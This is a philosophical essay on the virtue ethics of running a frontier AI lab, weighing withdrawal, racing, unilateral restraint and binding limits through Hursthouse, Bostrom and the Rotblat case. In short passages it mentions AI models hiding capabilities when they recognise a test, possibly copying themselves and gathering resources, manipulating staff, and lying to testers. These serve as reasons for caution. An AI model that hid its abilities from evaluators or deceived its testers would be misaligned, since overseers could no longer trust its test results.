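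A lab head cannot answer every complaint about risk by being careful. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) argue in *Dominating Risk Impositions* that imposing a risk can wrong people because of the unchecked power it involves, even if no harm results. One of their examples is a test of driverless cars in Arizona, where a resident complained that nobody had asked her family whether they wanted to take part. They draw on the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind.

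A lab head who limits herself alone makes the public safer, but she remains the kind master, since people's safety depends on her staying careful. If she keeps pace with her rivals, people depend on her in the same way and are in more danger. If she withdraws, she gives up the power, though it would be unjust to sell her best model to a reckless competitor in the process. Of the four options, only binding limits put the power under someone else's control. Maheshwari and Nyholm treat domination as a matter of degree that depends partly on how reliable and accessible the safeguards are. So even before there is a treaty, she could reduce it by giving an outside body the authority to halt her training runs.

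### Honesty about the danger

An honest person can keep some truths to herself, but not a hurtful one that somebody "really needs to know", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. People who may die because of a technology need to know what its makers think of it, just as Owen needed to know about his novel.

A lab head can mislead people without telling a lie. "Our current models pose little risk" may be true, but she is being dishonest if she says it to calm people who are really asking about the next model. She is also being dishonest if she gives the United Nations a frightening estimate and investors a soothing one. Staff need the truth too, because they are deciding whether to contribute their skills to the project. Regulators need to see the failed tests as well as the passed ones. She may withhold details that would help someone build a weapon, as long as she admits that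 she is withholding something.

An honest lab head would behave somewhat differently under each option:

- **If she withdraws**, she explains why and shares what the company has learned about the danger. She does not let people think that her departure has removed it.
- **If she keeps pace**, she says openly that she is doing something she considers dangerous. She does not describe her lab as the safe one unless she can show that it is.
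- **If she limits herself alone**, she promises only the restraint she expects to keep to under pressure, and says so promptly if she abandons it.
- **If she seeks binding limits**, her lobbyists ask for the same rules in private that she praises in public.

An honest lab head would also want to hire people who bring her bad news, and she would be ashamed of a good safety score she had got by choosing an easy test.

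### Benevolence and the cost of delay

Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day. He supposes that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise the average person's remaining life expectancy from about 40 years to about 1,400. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone, then launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means whenever *x* is below about 97%. If success gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would be about 33%.

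These numbers come from comparing launching now with never launching. A benevolent lab head could also wait until launching is safer. About 62 million people now die each year. With eight billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. So even if superintelligence would immediately end all other deaths, a year's delay would save lives on average if it reduced the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points, for instance from 10% to 9%. In Bostrom's fuller models, which allow for safety improving over time, the best policy is often to move fast towards the capability and then pause briefly before using it fully. Longer delays are best when the initial risk is high and safety improves slowly, though Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

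Häggström called Bostrom's argument for haste abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom acknowledges that he counts only people who are already alive. His calculation also leaves out much that people care about besides their own lifespans. A grandmother might turn down several extra centuries of life if they came with a one in ten chance that her grandchildren would die next year. Benevolence is concerned with what is really good for people, so a lab head cannot decide whether to hurry from life expectancies alone.

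She also can't treat delay as harmless. If she withdraws or slows down, she should be able to admit to a dying patient that he may die waiting for a cure, and she might use the company's existing models for medical research in the meantime. If she keeps pace, she should be able to show that the extra speed brings cures closer, which is doubtful when the computing power goes into generating advertisements. Delay is most useful when a binding limit applies to every lab, since a lab that waits alone may only change who launches first. A benevolent person would want the treaty to allow low-risk medical uses.

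Numbers this large can also make people stop feeling anything. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith admits that he easily loses emotional contact with the stakes when he works on very broad risks. He remembers a dinner with colleagues who were deciding on a global health grant, and how heavily they felt that real children would live or die. Ross and Athanassoulis, quoted in the engineering magazine *Structure*, say that a person of practical wisdom has the right emotions to the right degree. A lab head doesn't have to be constantly distressed, but if she has never lost sleep over a one in ten chance of killing everybody, she probably hasn't taken it in.

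### Courage

Aristotle placed courage between cowardice and rashness. Athanassoulis and Ross illustrate this with two people who face a lion. The rash one runs into its enclosure at the zoo to impress his friends, and the brave one stands her ground so that her children can get away. So we can't tell much about whether a lab head has courage from knowing that she is bold or cautious. In particular, being willing to risk other people's lives does not make her brave.

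The dangers she faces are mostly to her position, fortune and reputation. Gizmodo quotes Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic, as saying that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". A head who keeps pace with rivals because she cannot bear to disappoint her investors is a coward, even if the press calls her daring. One who withdraws may be brave, or may just want to avoid blame. Limiting her own lab unilaterally takes courage if she continues after a rival overtakes it. Seeking binding limits takes very little courage while she is only giving speeches, but much more once a law that would constrain her company has a chance of passing.

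Caution is not always timid. Hursthouse says that a girl who feels unready for motherhood may be showing a proper humility, or "a fearfulness that does not amount to cowardice". By the same reasoning, a lab head who says "we are not ready to build this" could be acting bravely.

Robin Phillips, in an essay for Mere Orthodoxy after Altman's brief removal from OpenAI in 2023, complains that discussions of AI safety neglect the character of engineers and managers. Phillips gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in 1983 when a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve many more, and risked his career by treating the report as a false alarm. Phillips infers that rules and procedures will never save us, but Petrov relied on his training, and he could use his judgment only because the system left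 a decision to him. A lab head could draw a more modest lesson: she should give a cautious employee the power to stop a training run, and never punish anyone for using it.

### Practical wisdom and culpable ignorance

Nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is, but a lab head who misjudges the risk is excused only if her ignorance is not her own fault. Ignorance that is a person's own fault is called culpable ignorance, and a lab head has unusually many opportunities for it.

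She could fail to look, though that would be hard in her job. It is easier to look and then go ahead anyway.

Häggström recalls that as the Manhattan Project prepared to test the first atom bomb, its physicists could not entirely rule out that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and judged this very unlikely, but they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". By then the test had already taken place, in July 1945. OpenAI released its model GPT-4 in 2023. In its technical report, the company wrote that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, and that further research was needed.

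Nothing terrible happened in either case, and we now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire. But Athanassoulis and Ross argue that we should judge a decision about risk by how reasonable it was at the time, whatever happened next. A lab head who takes an unreasonable risk with everyone's lives acts badly even if no harm results.

She might also put too much trust in her company's own tests. Häggström gives three reasons for doubting such tests. No finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet. A model clever enough to recognise a test might hide what it can do. Testing may itself be dangerous, because staff have to interact with a model before they know whether it can manipulate them. He concludes that developers should have to show that the risk is small before deploying a model. A lab head who knows about these problems cannot honestly treat a passed test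 as proof of safety.

A lab head who asks only whether the next model is acceptable could approve a series of releases whose combined risk she would have refused. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in return for continued AI development, and put his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure separately to each new model. If every release carried a 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be just under half.

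How the lab head describes her situation also matters. Athanassoulis and Ross imagine a woman who leaves her handbag on the floor of a café, where a thief takes it. She can say "I lost my handbag" or "my handbag was stolen", and the second description draws attention away from her carelessness. Similarly, "Powerful AI is coming" and "I am about to order a training run" may both be true, but a wise lab head would notice if she only ever used the first.

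The hardest failing to detect is a convenient estimate of risk. Suppose the lab head puts the risk at 3% and would have to stop if it were 10%. She may have reached the figure honestly. But if she checked every argument for 10% line by line and accepted the arguments for 3% with little scrutiny, her wishes shaped the estimate. Saying that the risk is unknowable can be just as convenient, if she takes it as permission to continue. People who leave the industry can also have self-serving estimates, since a high figure makes their departure look more heroic.

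Carlsmith describes some precautions that a lab head could borrow. He had set out many of his views in public before he joined Anthropic, which makes it easier to see whether they drift, and he planned to stay in touch with people who disagree with him. He did not rule out moving closer to his colleagues' opinions, since they might be right. At Open Philanthropy, his team had tried to explain its reasoning so that a thoughtful reader who did not trust the team could still check it. A lab head could likewise publish her risk estimate and pay her sharpest critics to attack it.

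The facts she most needs depend on what she plans to do. Before withdrawing, she should ask where her researchers and computers would go. To justify keeping pace, she needs evidence that her lab takes the place of a worse one rather than merely adding to the number of labs. If she pauses alone, she should know what her staff will do with the time. If she wants a treaty, she has to learn how one country could check that another was obeying it, a technical problem her own engineers might help solve.

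### The choice that remains

The v-rules forbid deceit, indifference and self-serving estimates whichever of the four options the lab head chooses. Withdrawing does not excuse her for lying about why she left, and she deserves no credit for campaigning for regulation if she only wants to burden smaller competitors.

The virtues also rule out keeping pace with rivals while making no serious effort to secure limits that bind every lab, though this policy may look respectable. A lab head who says the race leaves her no choice has a strong reason to want it to end. If she does nothing to end it, she is either feeble or does not much regret racing. Unlike the coal-hauling women in Hursthouse's example, who did not create the conditions that made their lives so hard, she helps maintain the pressure on other labs by keeping pace.

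This leaves the lab head three policies, each combined with a real effort to secure binding limits: withdrawing, keeping pace with other labs, or limiting only her own lab. An honest, just, benevolent and brave person could have reasons for any of them. Keeping pace is the hardest to defend because of the condition that justice sets. Suppose the overall risk of catastrophe is 10% with her lab at the frontier. Staying protects people if the risk would be 12% without her lab, but endangers them if it would be 9%. Nobody can measure a difference that small, however good their character.

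Hursthouse accepted that abortion has no single right answer, only "a variety of particular answers". Much of that variety comes from differences in women's lives. One woman is ill, another has four children, and a third is fifteen. The situations of frontier lab heads differ much less, because they are in the same race with similar technology and largely the same evidence. It is therefore harder to explain how one of them could be right to stop and another right to carry on.

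## Could two virtuous people choose differently, and would the criterion then give an answer?

Hursthouse accepted that two virtuous people might face the same choice in the same circumstances and act differently. In a footnote to her 1991 paper, she imagines one woman who takes her father off a life-support machine and another who leaves hers on it. Hursthouse says both act rightly, provided neither thinks what the other does is wrong.

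This could vindicate both a lab head who withdraws and one who carries on, but it could also be an evasion. Critics of virtue ethics have complained for decades that it gives no definite answer, and they mean several things by this. A lab head may be unable to tell what a virtuous person would do in her place. Two virtues may seem to require opposite actions. Virtuous people may really differ, like the two daughters. Or people may simply assert that an act is brave or reckless, with no way to argue about it. Hursthouse answers all of these complaints, but most of her answers rely on experience, and nobody has experience of building machines much cleverer than people.

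### Guessing what a wise person would do

In *On Some Vices of Virtue Ethics* (1984), Louden complained that we often cannot tell what a moral exemplar would do in our place. Hursthouse replied that we can ask someone wiser than ourselves or use the v-rules.

Asking someone wiser usually works. A new manager who has to dismiss a friend can talk to an older manager who has done it. The head of a frontier lab has no such person to ask about superintelligence, because practical wisdom comes from experience and no society has lived with an AI that can outwit everyone in it.

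Much of a lab head's situation is familiar, though. She is rich, people flatter her, she is afraid of being overtaken, and her staff may be reluctant to bring her bad news. A retired general or the former head of a drug company could give her excellent advice about all of this, but couldn't tell her whether adding a careful competitor makes a race safer.

The v-rules have the same limits. A lab head can obey "do not deceive your investors" without knowing anything about future AI, but to obey "do not be reckless" she needs some idea of how likely a disaster is and how much care people can reasonably expect of her.

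Duclos, in *Virtue Ethics and Action Guidance*, argues that virtue words guide action only within a way of life that gives them content. If a guide on Mount Everest says only "make smart choices", his clients will probably never leave base camp. Duclos's main example, from Jonathan Lear's book *Radical Hope*, is the Crow, a Native American people. For a Crow warrior, courage included stealing an enemy's horse and taking a weapon from an enemy who was still alive. After the American government moved the Crow to a reservation, stealing a horse was just a crime, and a man who told himself to be courageous no longer knew what to do.

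A lab head has not lost her way of life as the Crow did. She still deals with boards, courts and journalists, so "honest" and "cowardly" mean roughly what they always did. The meaning of "reckless" is less secure. We learned to apply the word to drivers, surgeons and mine owners, in fields where people gradually worked out what counts as reasonable care after many accidents. Nobody can learn from repeated accidents how much care to take to prevent one that would leave no survivors.

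In reply to Louden's complaint, Kawall asks why we should assume that ordinary people can easily find the right act in a highly demanding situation. If a theory made such choices look easy, we would have reason to distrust it. This is a sensible defence of the theory, but it doesn't help a worried lab head. With a technology this new, even a fully virtuous person might be just as stuck, though she would realise it, whereas the defence suggests that someone wiser would struggle less.

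### When virtues pull in different directions

Hursthouse gives two examples of conflict between virtues. Charity may prompt someone to kill a person in her care who is suffering terribly, while justice forbids it. It might be honest and loyal to tell your brother that his wife is unfaithful, but kinder to keep quiet.

Hursthouse replies that deontologists have the same problem, and that a single rule can conflict with itself. She uses Bernard Williams's case of Jim, who must either kill one innocent person or allow a captain to kill twenty. "Preserve life" requires Jim not to kill the one, but also to save the twenty. Similarly, "protect people from dangerous AI" could require a lab head both to stop building it and to continue so that somebody careful is building it. Hursthouse's reply answers the deontologists, but it doesn't help the lab head decide what to do.

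Hursthouse's more helpful reply is that some conflicts are only apparent, because the person has misapplied a word such as "loyalty". Suppose a lab head learns that her newest model lied to its testers. Honesty seems to call for an announcement, while loyalty to her staff, who have worked on the launch for a year, seems to call for silence. Any experienced manager could tell her that involving staff in a cover-up is not loyal to them, so loyalty gives her no reason to stay silent.

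The conflict between withdrawing and staying is harder to dissolve. Justice seems to require the lab's head to stop endangering people who never agreed to it, while benevolence seems to require her to stay and reduce the danger. People have learned from many bad outcomes that hiding a painful truth is often not really kind. To learn in the same way that staying at the frontier is not really benevolent, someone would need to have seen several such races end. In *Normative Virtue Ethics*, Hursthouse claims only that her theory can resolve the dilemmas that are resolvable. She leaves open whether some are irresolvable, and an irresolvable dilemma in which every option is terrible raises further problems.

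### "All assertion and no argument"

The criticism that Hursthouse took most seriously in 1991 was that virtue theory is "all assertion and no argument". She found the clearest version in a 1980 book review by the philosopher Onora O'Neill. A virtue theorist who writes about a real moral issue has to rely on her readers to apply words like "callous" as she does. If another virtue theorist applies them differently, the critic says, the theory can't show which of them is right, so it can only repeat conventional wisdom where everyone already agrees.

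Hursthouse's reply, that a moral theory need not work for any clever adolescent, depends on the contrast with adults who have lived longer and know better. Nobody has that kind of experience with superintelligence, and there is very little conventional wisdom about it for a virtue ethicist to repeat. Hursthouse admitted that her answer relied on her own view of what an adequate moral theory must be like, so she had rejected the criticism without showing that it rested on a misunderstanding.

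Still, the critics exaggerate. If one person calls a training run brave and another calls it reckless, they can compare it with acts they agree about. They can ask whether anyone could have stopped the run halfway, who outside the company had checked the plan, and why the company was in a hurry. A lab head who started her most dangerous run on the evening before a public holiday, with half the monitoring team away, was clearly reckless.

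### Two heads who disagree about the facts

Suppose Mara and Ines are equally virtuous and run similar frontier labs. They share all their values, and both want to do whatever leaves people in the least danger. To use invented figures, both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if a lab like theirs carries on. Mara believes withdrawing would cut the risk to 9%, while Ines believes it would raise the risk to 12%. So Mara withdraws and Ines stays.

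Each of them has added up two effects. With one fewer competitor, the remaining labs would hurry less but have less safety research to draw on. Mara thinks the slower race would lower the risk by three percentage points and the lost research would raise it by two. Ines thinks the slower race would lower it by one point and the lost research would raise it by three.

This is a disagreement about facts. If each accepted the other's figures, Mara would stay and Ines would withdraw. They could make progress by finding out what rivals did the last time a lab fell behind, or how often other companies use a careful lab's safety research. Further reflection on justice would not help, because they already agree about it. Much of the disagreement between Carlsmith and Bengio also seems to be factual.

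A humble person who hears that someone equally wise has reached the opposite conclusion becomes less sure of her own. If *q* is the probability that Ines's estimate is correct, the expected risk after withdrawing, in per cent, is 9(1 − *q*) + 12*q*, which equals 9 + 3*q*. This is less than 10 only if *q* is below one third. So if Mara and Ines talk and come to think both estimates equally likely, they will expect a risk of 10.5% after withdrawal, and both will stay. If Mara's original estimate had been 7%, they would have expected a risk of 9.5%, and both would have withdrawn. Humility may lead them to the same choice, but their agreement doesn't show whose estimate was better.

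Suppose instead that they never agree, and that Mara was correct all along. Whether Ines acted rightly depends on what Hursthouse's phrase "in the circumstances" covers. If it covers facts nobody could have known, Ines acted wrongly, and the criterion could not have guided her. If it covers only what she could reasonably have known, she acted rightly, although she left everyone in more danger.

It makes more sense to count only what she could have known, since blameless ignorance is an excuse. But that excuse does not make Ines admirable. Kawall imagines a doctor who treats about a hundred villagers for a mild disease. She chooses the best treatment available and permanently harms them all, because they have an allergy she had no reason to suspect. Kawall thinks that her action was justified and that she deserves no blame, but that nobody could plausibly call it admirable. He uses the example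 against Michael Slote, whose theory judges acts by their motives, but it applies equally to a careful but unlucky lab head.

### A disagreement that better evidence would not end

Now suppose that new evidence convinces both women that withdrawing would raise the risk from 10% to 12%. Ines still stays, as she would for any reduction in risk. Mara still withdraws. She thinks that endangering people herself is worse than failing to reduce a danger that others create, so she would order a training run only if withdrawing added at least five percentage points to the risk.

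They no longer disagree about any fact that bears on the choice. Ines can point out that two percentage points amount to 160 million expected deaths, and Mara can reply that Ines is about to give an order that may help to kill everybody, but neither would be telling the other anything new.

To see what the criterion implies, suppose also that every virtuous person is about as reluctant as Mara, about as willing as Ines, or somewhere in between. The answer then depends on how much difference withdrawing would make:

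| Risk if the lab withdraws (10% if it stays) | Mara | Ines | What follows from the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | Withdraws | Withdraws | Staying is wrong |
| 12% | Withdraws | Stays | Either is permissible |
| 20% | Stays | Stays | Withdrawing is wrong |

Hursthouse's formula, "what a virtuous agent would do", is ambiguous when virtuous agents would choose differently. If it means what all of them would do, neither choice is right at 12%. If it means what at least one of them would do, both are right, and her footnote about the two daughters shows that she intended this. A definition by the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes the point clearer. She holds that an act is wrong if a person with practical wisdom characteristically would not do it and would feel guilty if he did. So anything such a person *might* do is not wrong, and an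 act is a duty if no such person would leave it undone.

The difference between a duty and a permission affects what a lab head may say about herself and others. Every virtuous person in her position would be honest about the danger and press for limits that bind all the labs, so she must do both, and others may blame her if she doesn't. If only some virtuous people would stay at the frontier, she may stay, but she may not claim that any responsible person would do the same or that the race left her no choice. She also may not call a rival who withdraws naive or self-righteous, and the rival may not call her a murderer for staying.

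Such tolerance is harder for lab heads than for Hursthouse's two daughters. Each daughter decides only about her own father, and her choice doesn't affect the other's father, whereas Mara and Ines each make a decision that could kill the other's children. In wartime, we do respect both the soldier who fights for a just cause and the pacifist who refuses, even if the refusal leaves the pacifist's country slightly weaker. But a lab head is more like a general than a private, and we would find it harder to respect a general who became a pacifist just before a battle.

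The criterion doesn't supply Mara's figure of five points, and virtuous people presumably don't have such numbers in mind. There may be no exact point at which withdrawing becomes wrong. That vagueness seems tolerable, since most of us couldn't say exactly how much danger a parent must face to rescue a child, yet we still know that some parents did too little. The greater practical difficulty is knowing which row of the table applies. A lab head who says that good people could go either way is assuming that she is in the 12% row, but if she is in the 9% row, she has no permission to stay.

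### Would another theory settle it?

Replacing Hursthouse's criterion with utilitarianism would not settle Mara and Ines's original disagreement. Each would still have to reduce the risk, so Mara would still withdraw, because she believes that withdrawing would do this, and Ines would still stay, because she believes that staying would. If utilitarians say instead that the right act is the one that *actually* turns out best, one of the two women is wrong, but nobody can know which before they have to choose.

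Utilitarianism does better at giving a definite answer once Mara and Ines agree on the facts. If only the number of deaths matters, then on the utilitarian view both should stay whenever withdrawing would raise the risk at all. But nobody can estimate the risk precisely enough to apply this rule, since an increase of even a thousandth of a percentage point would mean 80,000 expected deaths. Utilitarians also have disagreements that evidence won't settle. Someone who counts only people now alive may accept a good deal of risk for faster cures, while someone who gives equal weight to all future generations will accept much less.

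A deontologist could adopt the rule that nobody may expose others to a serious risk of death without their consent. Mara and Ines would then both have to withdraw, whatever the figures. This answer is definite too, but many deontologists also recognise a duty to protect people from serious danger, and the two rules conflict when withdrawing would double the risk to 20%. The deontologist then has to use judgment to rank them or write an exception into one of them.

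The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when philosophers tried to settle medical controversies with general rules in the 1960s and 1970s, more and more of them agreed on the rules but still took opposite sides on the controversies. Hursthouse co-wrote the entry, so it is not a neutral source, but people who have served on ethics committees will probably believe it. The other theories can give a lab head more definite instructions than the criterion does, but she still has to choose between the theories, and two virtuous people might make that choice differently too.

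### Joseph Rotblat and the colleagues who stayed

The scientists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, faced a similar choice. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to its laboratory at Los Alamos in January 1944 and was the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons, though others with active consciences stayed.

Many of them had joined because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. The chemist Glenn Seaborg told the Academy of Achievement that it was terrifying to think they were losing that race. By the time Rotblat arrived, Germany was no longer much of a competitor. According to *Nuclear archaeology reassesses Heisenberg's last reactor experiment*, Germany gave nuclear research a lower priority after military setbacks in 1942. Until then, the Americans had been trying to close a lead they believed the Germans had.

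Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account* that he worked on the bomb only to prevent a Nazi victory. In March 1944, he was shocked to hear General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then allies. Late that year, when it became clear that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, he asked to go home, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

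Rotblat acted differently from his colleagues partly because he knew more. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, he explains that his friend James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told him in October 1944 about intelligence that the Germans were not working on a bomb. Most people at Los Alamos had no such source. To this extent, Rotblat and his colleagues were like Mara and Ines before they agreed on the figures. Rotblat also felt a special responsibility because he believed he had started the British work on the bomb.

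But Germany surrendered in May 1945, and nearly everyone carried on. Rotblat lists the reasons colleagues with a social conscience gave him. Most often, they were curious whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but were afraid of harming their careers. The v-rules distinguish between these people even though all of them stayed. Putting a career first was cowardly, and curiosity was a light-minded reason to finish such a weapon. Wanting to save soldiers' lives was benevolent, and a virtuous person could have stayed for that reason if she had good grounds for thinking the bomb would save them.

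Robert Wilson, who led the group in which Rotblat worked, came closest to debating the question fully. He had been a pacifist before the war. In the same museum's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, recorded in 1982, he describes a meeting he called in early 1945 to ask why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, warned him that the meeting would get him into trouble with the security officers, then attended and dominated the discussion. The twenty or so people there concluded that they should build the bomb and demonstrate it before the founding conference of the United Nations, due in April. Otherwise, they reasoned, the military might keep it secret, and the nations would organise the peace without knowing that it existed.

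This was a serious argument, and a good person could have accepted it, though Wilson later called it a "rationalization". The conference opened in April, the first test took place in July, and the first public demonstration was the destruction of Hiroshima. The group's reason for continuing its work had depended on the April date, but nobody seems to have stopped when it passed. A lab head who stays at the frontier until a particular condition is met could write the condition down and ask someone outside the company to remind her of it.

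Neither Seaborg's staying nor Rotblat's leaving achieved much, at least before the bombs fell. Seaborg served on a committee of project scientists, chaired by James Franck, that questioned whether to use the bomb on Japan at all, but the government used it on two cities. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was going, so his colleagues heard that he was worried about his wife in Poland. His influence came later, through the Pugwash conferences on arms control, with which he shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

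Rotblat's motives may have been more complicated than he suggested. In *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, his biographer Brown (2025) calls the circumstances of his departure "far more complicated" than his published account, though "no less noble". *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) identifies papers that are inconsistent with parts of that account. If he also had private reasons to leave, his case is weaker evidence that conscience alone can lead good people to choose differently. He was also one of a great many scientists, so his departure hardly affected the project. Groves's position was more like a lab head's, and Rotblat never expected Groves to stop.

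In August 1939, Rotblat tried asking someone wiser, his old professor in Poland, Ludwik Wertenstein. He showed Wertenstein his rough calculations for a bomb and asked whether he ought to work on it. Wertenstein could find nothing wrong with the physics. He said the decision was for Rotblat's own conscience, but that he himself would not do it. Within weeks Germany had overrun Poland, and Rotblat decided to begin. Forty years after leaving Los Alamos, he wrote that he could not guarantee he would act differently in a similar situation.

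## Would a virtuous person ever have come to run such a lab?

Wertenstein told Rotblat that he himself would not start work on a bomb. Asking what a virtuous person would do if "placed at the head" of a frontier lab skips the decision whether to start such work. The phrase suggests that she simply finds herself chief executive, with rivals already racing. Real lab heads founded their companies or accepted the job, and some of them may have done wrong in getting there. This matters for the virtuous-agent criterion because Hursthouse accepts that no act is right in circumstances that no virtuous person could have got herself into.

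### The man who promised to marry two women

In *On Virtue Ethics*, Hursthouse imagines a man who told two women, A and B, that he would marry them, and then fathered a child with each. He can marry only one, and it would be worse to abandon A. Hursthouse therefore thinks that marrying A is the right decision, but not a right act. She denies that he acts well, as van Zyl explains in *Can virtuous people emerge from tragic dilemmas having acted well?*, because he also breaks his promise to B.

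The man may protest that he now wants to do what is right and start afresh. In a passage that Kawall quotes, Hursthouse speaks for someone in this position: "I should have thought of that before." She had similarly argued that a woman may be right to have an abortion and still have grounds for guilt, if her own irresponsibility helped cause the pregnancy.

Kawall changes Williams's story about Jim and the captain so that Jim has foolishly provoked the captain himself. Jim may now be obliged to shoot one innocent person to save the rest, but we would hesitate to praise him for it. The shooting would then be right in Hursthouse's sense of being obligatory, but not in her sense of being admirable.

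A founder who helped start the AI race, and now says that somebody careful has to stay in it, is in a similar position to this Jim. She may be right, but she helped create the hurry among rivals that she cites, so she cannot treat it as mere bad luck.

The idea of a right decision without a right act doesn't explain what makes the decision right. For tragic dilemmas, Hursthouse finds the right decision by asking what a virtuous person would decide. We cannot do that here because, as van Zyl points out, a virtuous person would not be facing a dilemma that her own wrongdoing had created. Something else has to make marrying A the right decision.

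The obvious option is to apply the v-rules, since abandoning A would be callous. Nieswandt and Hlobil (2018), in *Virtues for the Imperfect*, object that this argument is circular. Following Aristotle, they hold that what counts as brave or kind in a situation depends on what a wise person would choose in it, and no wise person could be in this one.

The objection seems too strong. We can apply Hursthouse's test for cruelty to the man by asking whether his purpose justifies the pain he causes, without picturing a wise person with two fiancées. Answering may take wisdom, but a wise friend could answer without being in his situation. So there can be a right decision without a right act. However, we identify that decision by using the v-rules, without any help from the criterion.

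### What belongs in "the circumstances"

A defender of the criterion might try to describe the situation so that a virtuous person could be in it. Bernard Williams thought this hopeless, arguing that a practically wise person cannot be in circumstances "defined partly in terms of the agent's ethical imperfection" (quoted in Vogelmann 2024, *Squeezing the good into the right*). Williams was thinking of present weaknesses, such as a lack of self-control, but past wrongs raise the same problem.

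Suppose a founder recruited her first researchers by promising to stop if her models became dangerous, and never meant it. If her circumstances include this lie, no virtuous person can be in them, so it seems that nothing she does now can be right. Kawall mentions a stranger result, due to Frans Svensson and Jens Johansson. If the criterion means "if a virtuous person were in these circumstances, she would do this", the "if" part describes something impossible. Logicians usually treat such a statement as true whatever follows the "if" part. Everything the founder does would then be right, including destroying the evidence.

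If we leave the lie out, we are imagining a virtuous newcomer who has just taken over. She has deceived nobody and broken no promise, so she has nothing to confess or make up for. The founder would then have no duty to confess or make amends, which is what she most plainly ought to do.

Kawall illustrates the difficulty with two prisoners, one wrongly convicted of a violent crime and one guilty. Both step in to stop an assault on a vulnerable new prisoner. If their histories are part of their circumstances, only the innocent man can act rightly, though the guilty man does the same thing. In Kawall's example, the guilty man is later released and goes without heating and proper meals to buy school materials for his son. His poverty stems from his crime, and it would be harsh to say that this keeps him from acting rightly for decades.

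Svensson and Johansson suggest, without endorsing the idea, that we could solve the problem by imagining someone who committed the wrong and became virtuous *afterwards*. She would still have that past and the duties of repair that come with it. Kawall calls this clever but asks whether anyone could be virtuous moments after a heinous crime. That worry is less serious for a founder who lied ten years ago. If she has since become honest, she will tell her researchers the truth and be wary of her own reasons for staying in charge.

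Nieswandt and Hlobil similarly start with a virtuous person and ask what she would do if she ended up in the bad situation, even though she might no longer be fully virtuous once there. A healthy person's immune system is ready to make antibodies against diseases she never catches. They argue that a virtuous person is likewise ready to limit the damage from bad choices she never makes, because a character without this readiness would be better for having it.

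The comparison works well for a single lapse but is less convincing after years of wrongdoing, which can damage the readiness itself. For example, a founder who has told investors for a decade that her lab is the careful one may have come to believe it.

Vogelmann answers that we should share a virtuous person's values rather than copy her acts. He is writing about character flaws, but the advice also applies to past wrongs. An honest founder would have told her recruits the truth at the start, but a founder who didn't can respect the same value by telling them now.

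On all three proposals, the founder should repair what she has done. But if she helped start a race, they don't settle whether she should repair that by leaving or by staying to make the race safer. Like a man who has accidentally set fire to a building, she should help, but having caused the problem gives her no special claim to lead the response.

### Three routes to the same office

Suppose Clara, Hugh and Beatriz run labs with similar models, the same rivals and the same 10% risk of catastrophe.

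Clara founded her lab eight years ago because she wanted to be first, even though she expected a well-funded newcomer to make the older labs hurry. She still has plenty of guidance. She should say publicly that she expected this, and use her money and influence to slow the race. She may use the replacement argument only if she admits that she helped make its first premise true. In van Zyl's version of the marriage case, B releases the man from his obligation by telling him that she no longer wants his support. Clara owes repair to everyone she put at risk, and nobody can release her on behalf of them all.

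Van Zyl suggests that people in such positions should focus on avoiding what a vicious person would do. Nieswandt and Hlobil reply that nobody could have every vice, since some are opposites, like cowardice and rashness. If Clara were cowardly, she might resign to escape blame, and if she were rash, she would keep racing. Clara can therefore use Van Zyl's advice to recognize two bad motives, but not to decide whether to stay.

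Kawall would assess someone like Clara by asking how responsible she is for her circumstances and how serious her past faults are in proportion to them. One of his characters, Javier, is supposed to be watching children in a pool. He drinks too much, dozes off, wakes to their screams and by luck saves a child who has strayed into the deep end. Javier did what he had to do, but that doesn't make him a hero. If Clara halts a dangerous training run, she deserves about as much credit as Javier.

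Hugh founded his lab when hardly anyone else was building such systems and most experts thought the danger was many decades away. He shared his safety research, and a few years later other companies copied his methods and began to race. A virtuous person could have made the same choices, so the criterion applies to Hugh in the ordinary way and he can act rightly.

He could do so even if he had been a little vain or careless at the start. Kawall imagines that you insult a rude stranger in a shopping mall. The stranger turns out to have a gun and threatens everyone nearby. You then talk him into releasing the other shoppers and giving himself up. Your insult is a small fault, but what you do next is excellent.

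Hugh's initial good faith doesn't excuse him indefinitely, though. If he saw in 2022 that he was in a dangerous race, and carried on without much thought until 2026 because business was good, he has four years of wrongdoing to answer for and is more like Clara than the shopper. Rotblat also began in good faith, but he left Los Alamos within three months of hearing that the Germans were not building a bomb.

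Beatriz took over her lab last year, when its founder retired. She did not start the race and has no reason to feel remorse about it, but she cannot dismiss the company's promises because they were made before her time. If her predecessor promised the staff a pause under certain conditions, she has to keep that promise or explain to them why she won't. She can also apologise on the company's behalf for wrongs she had no part in.

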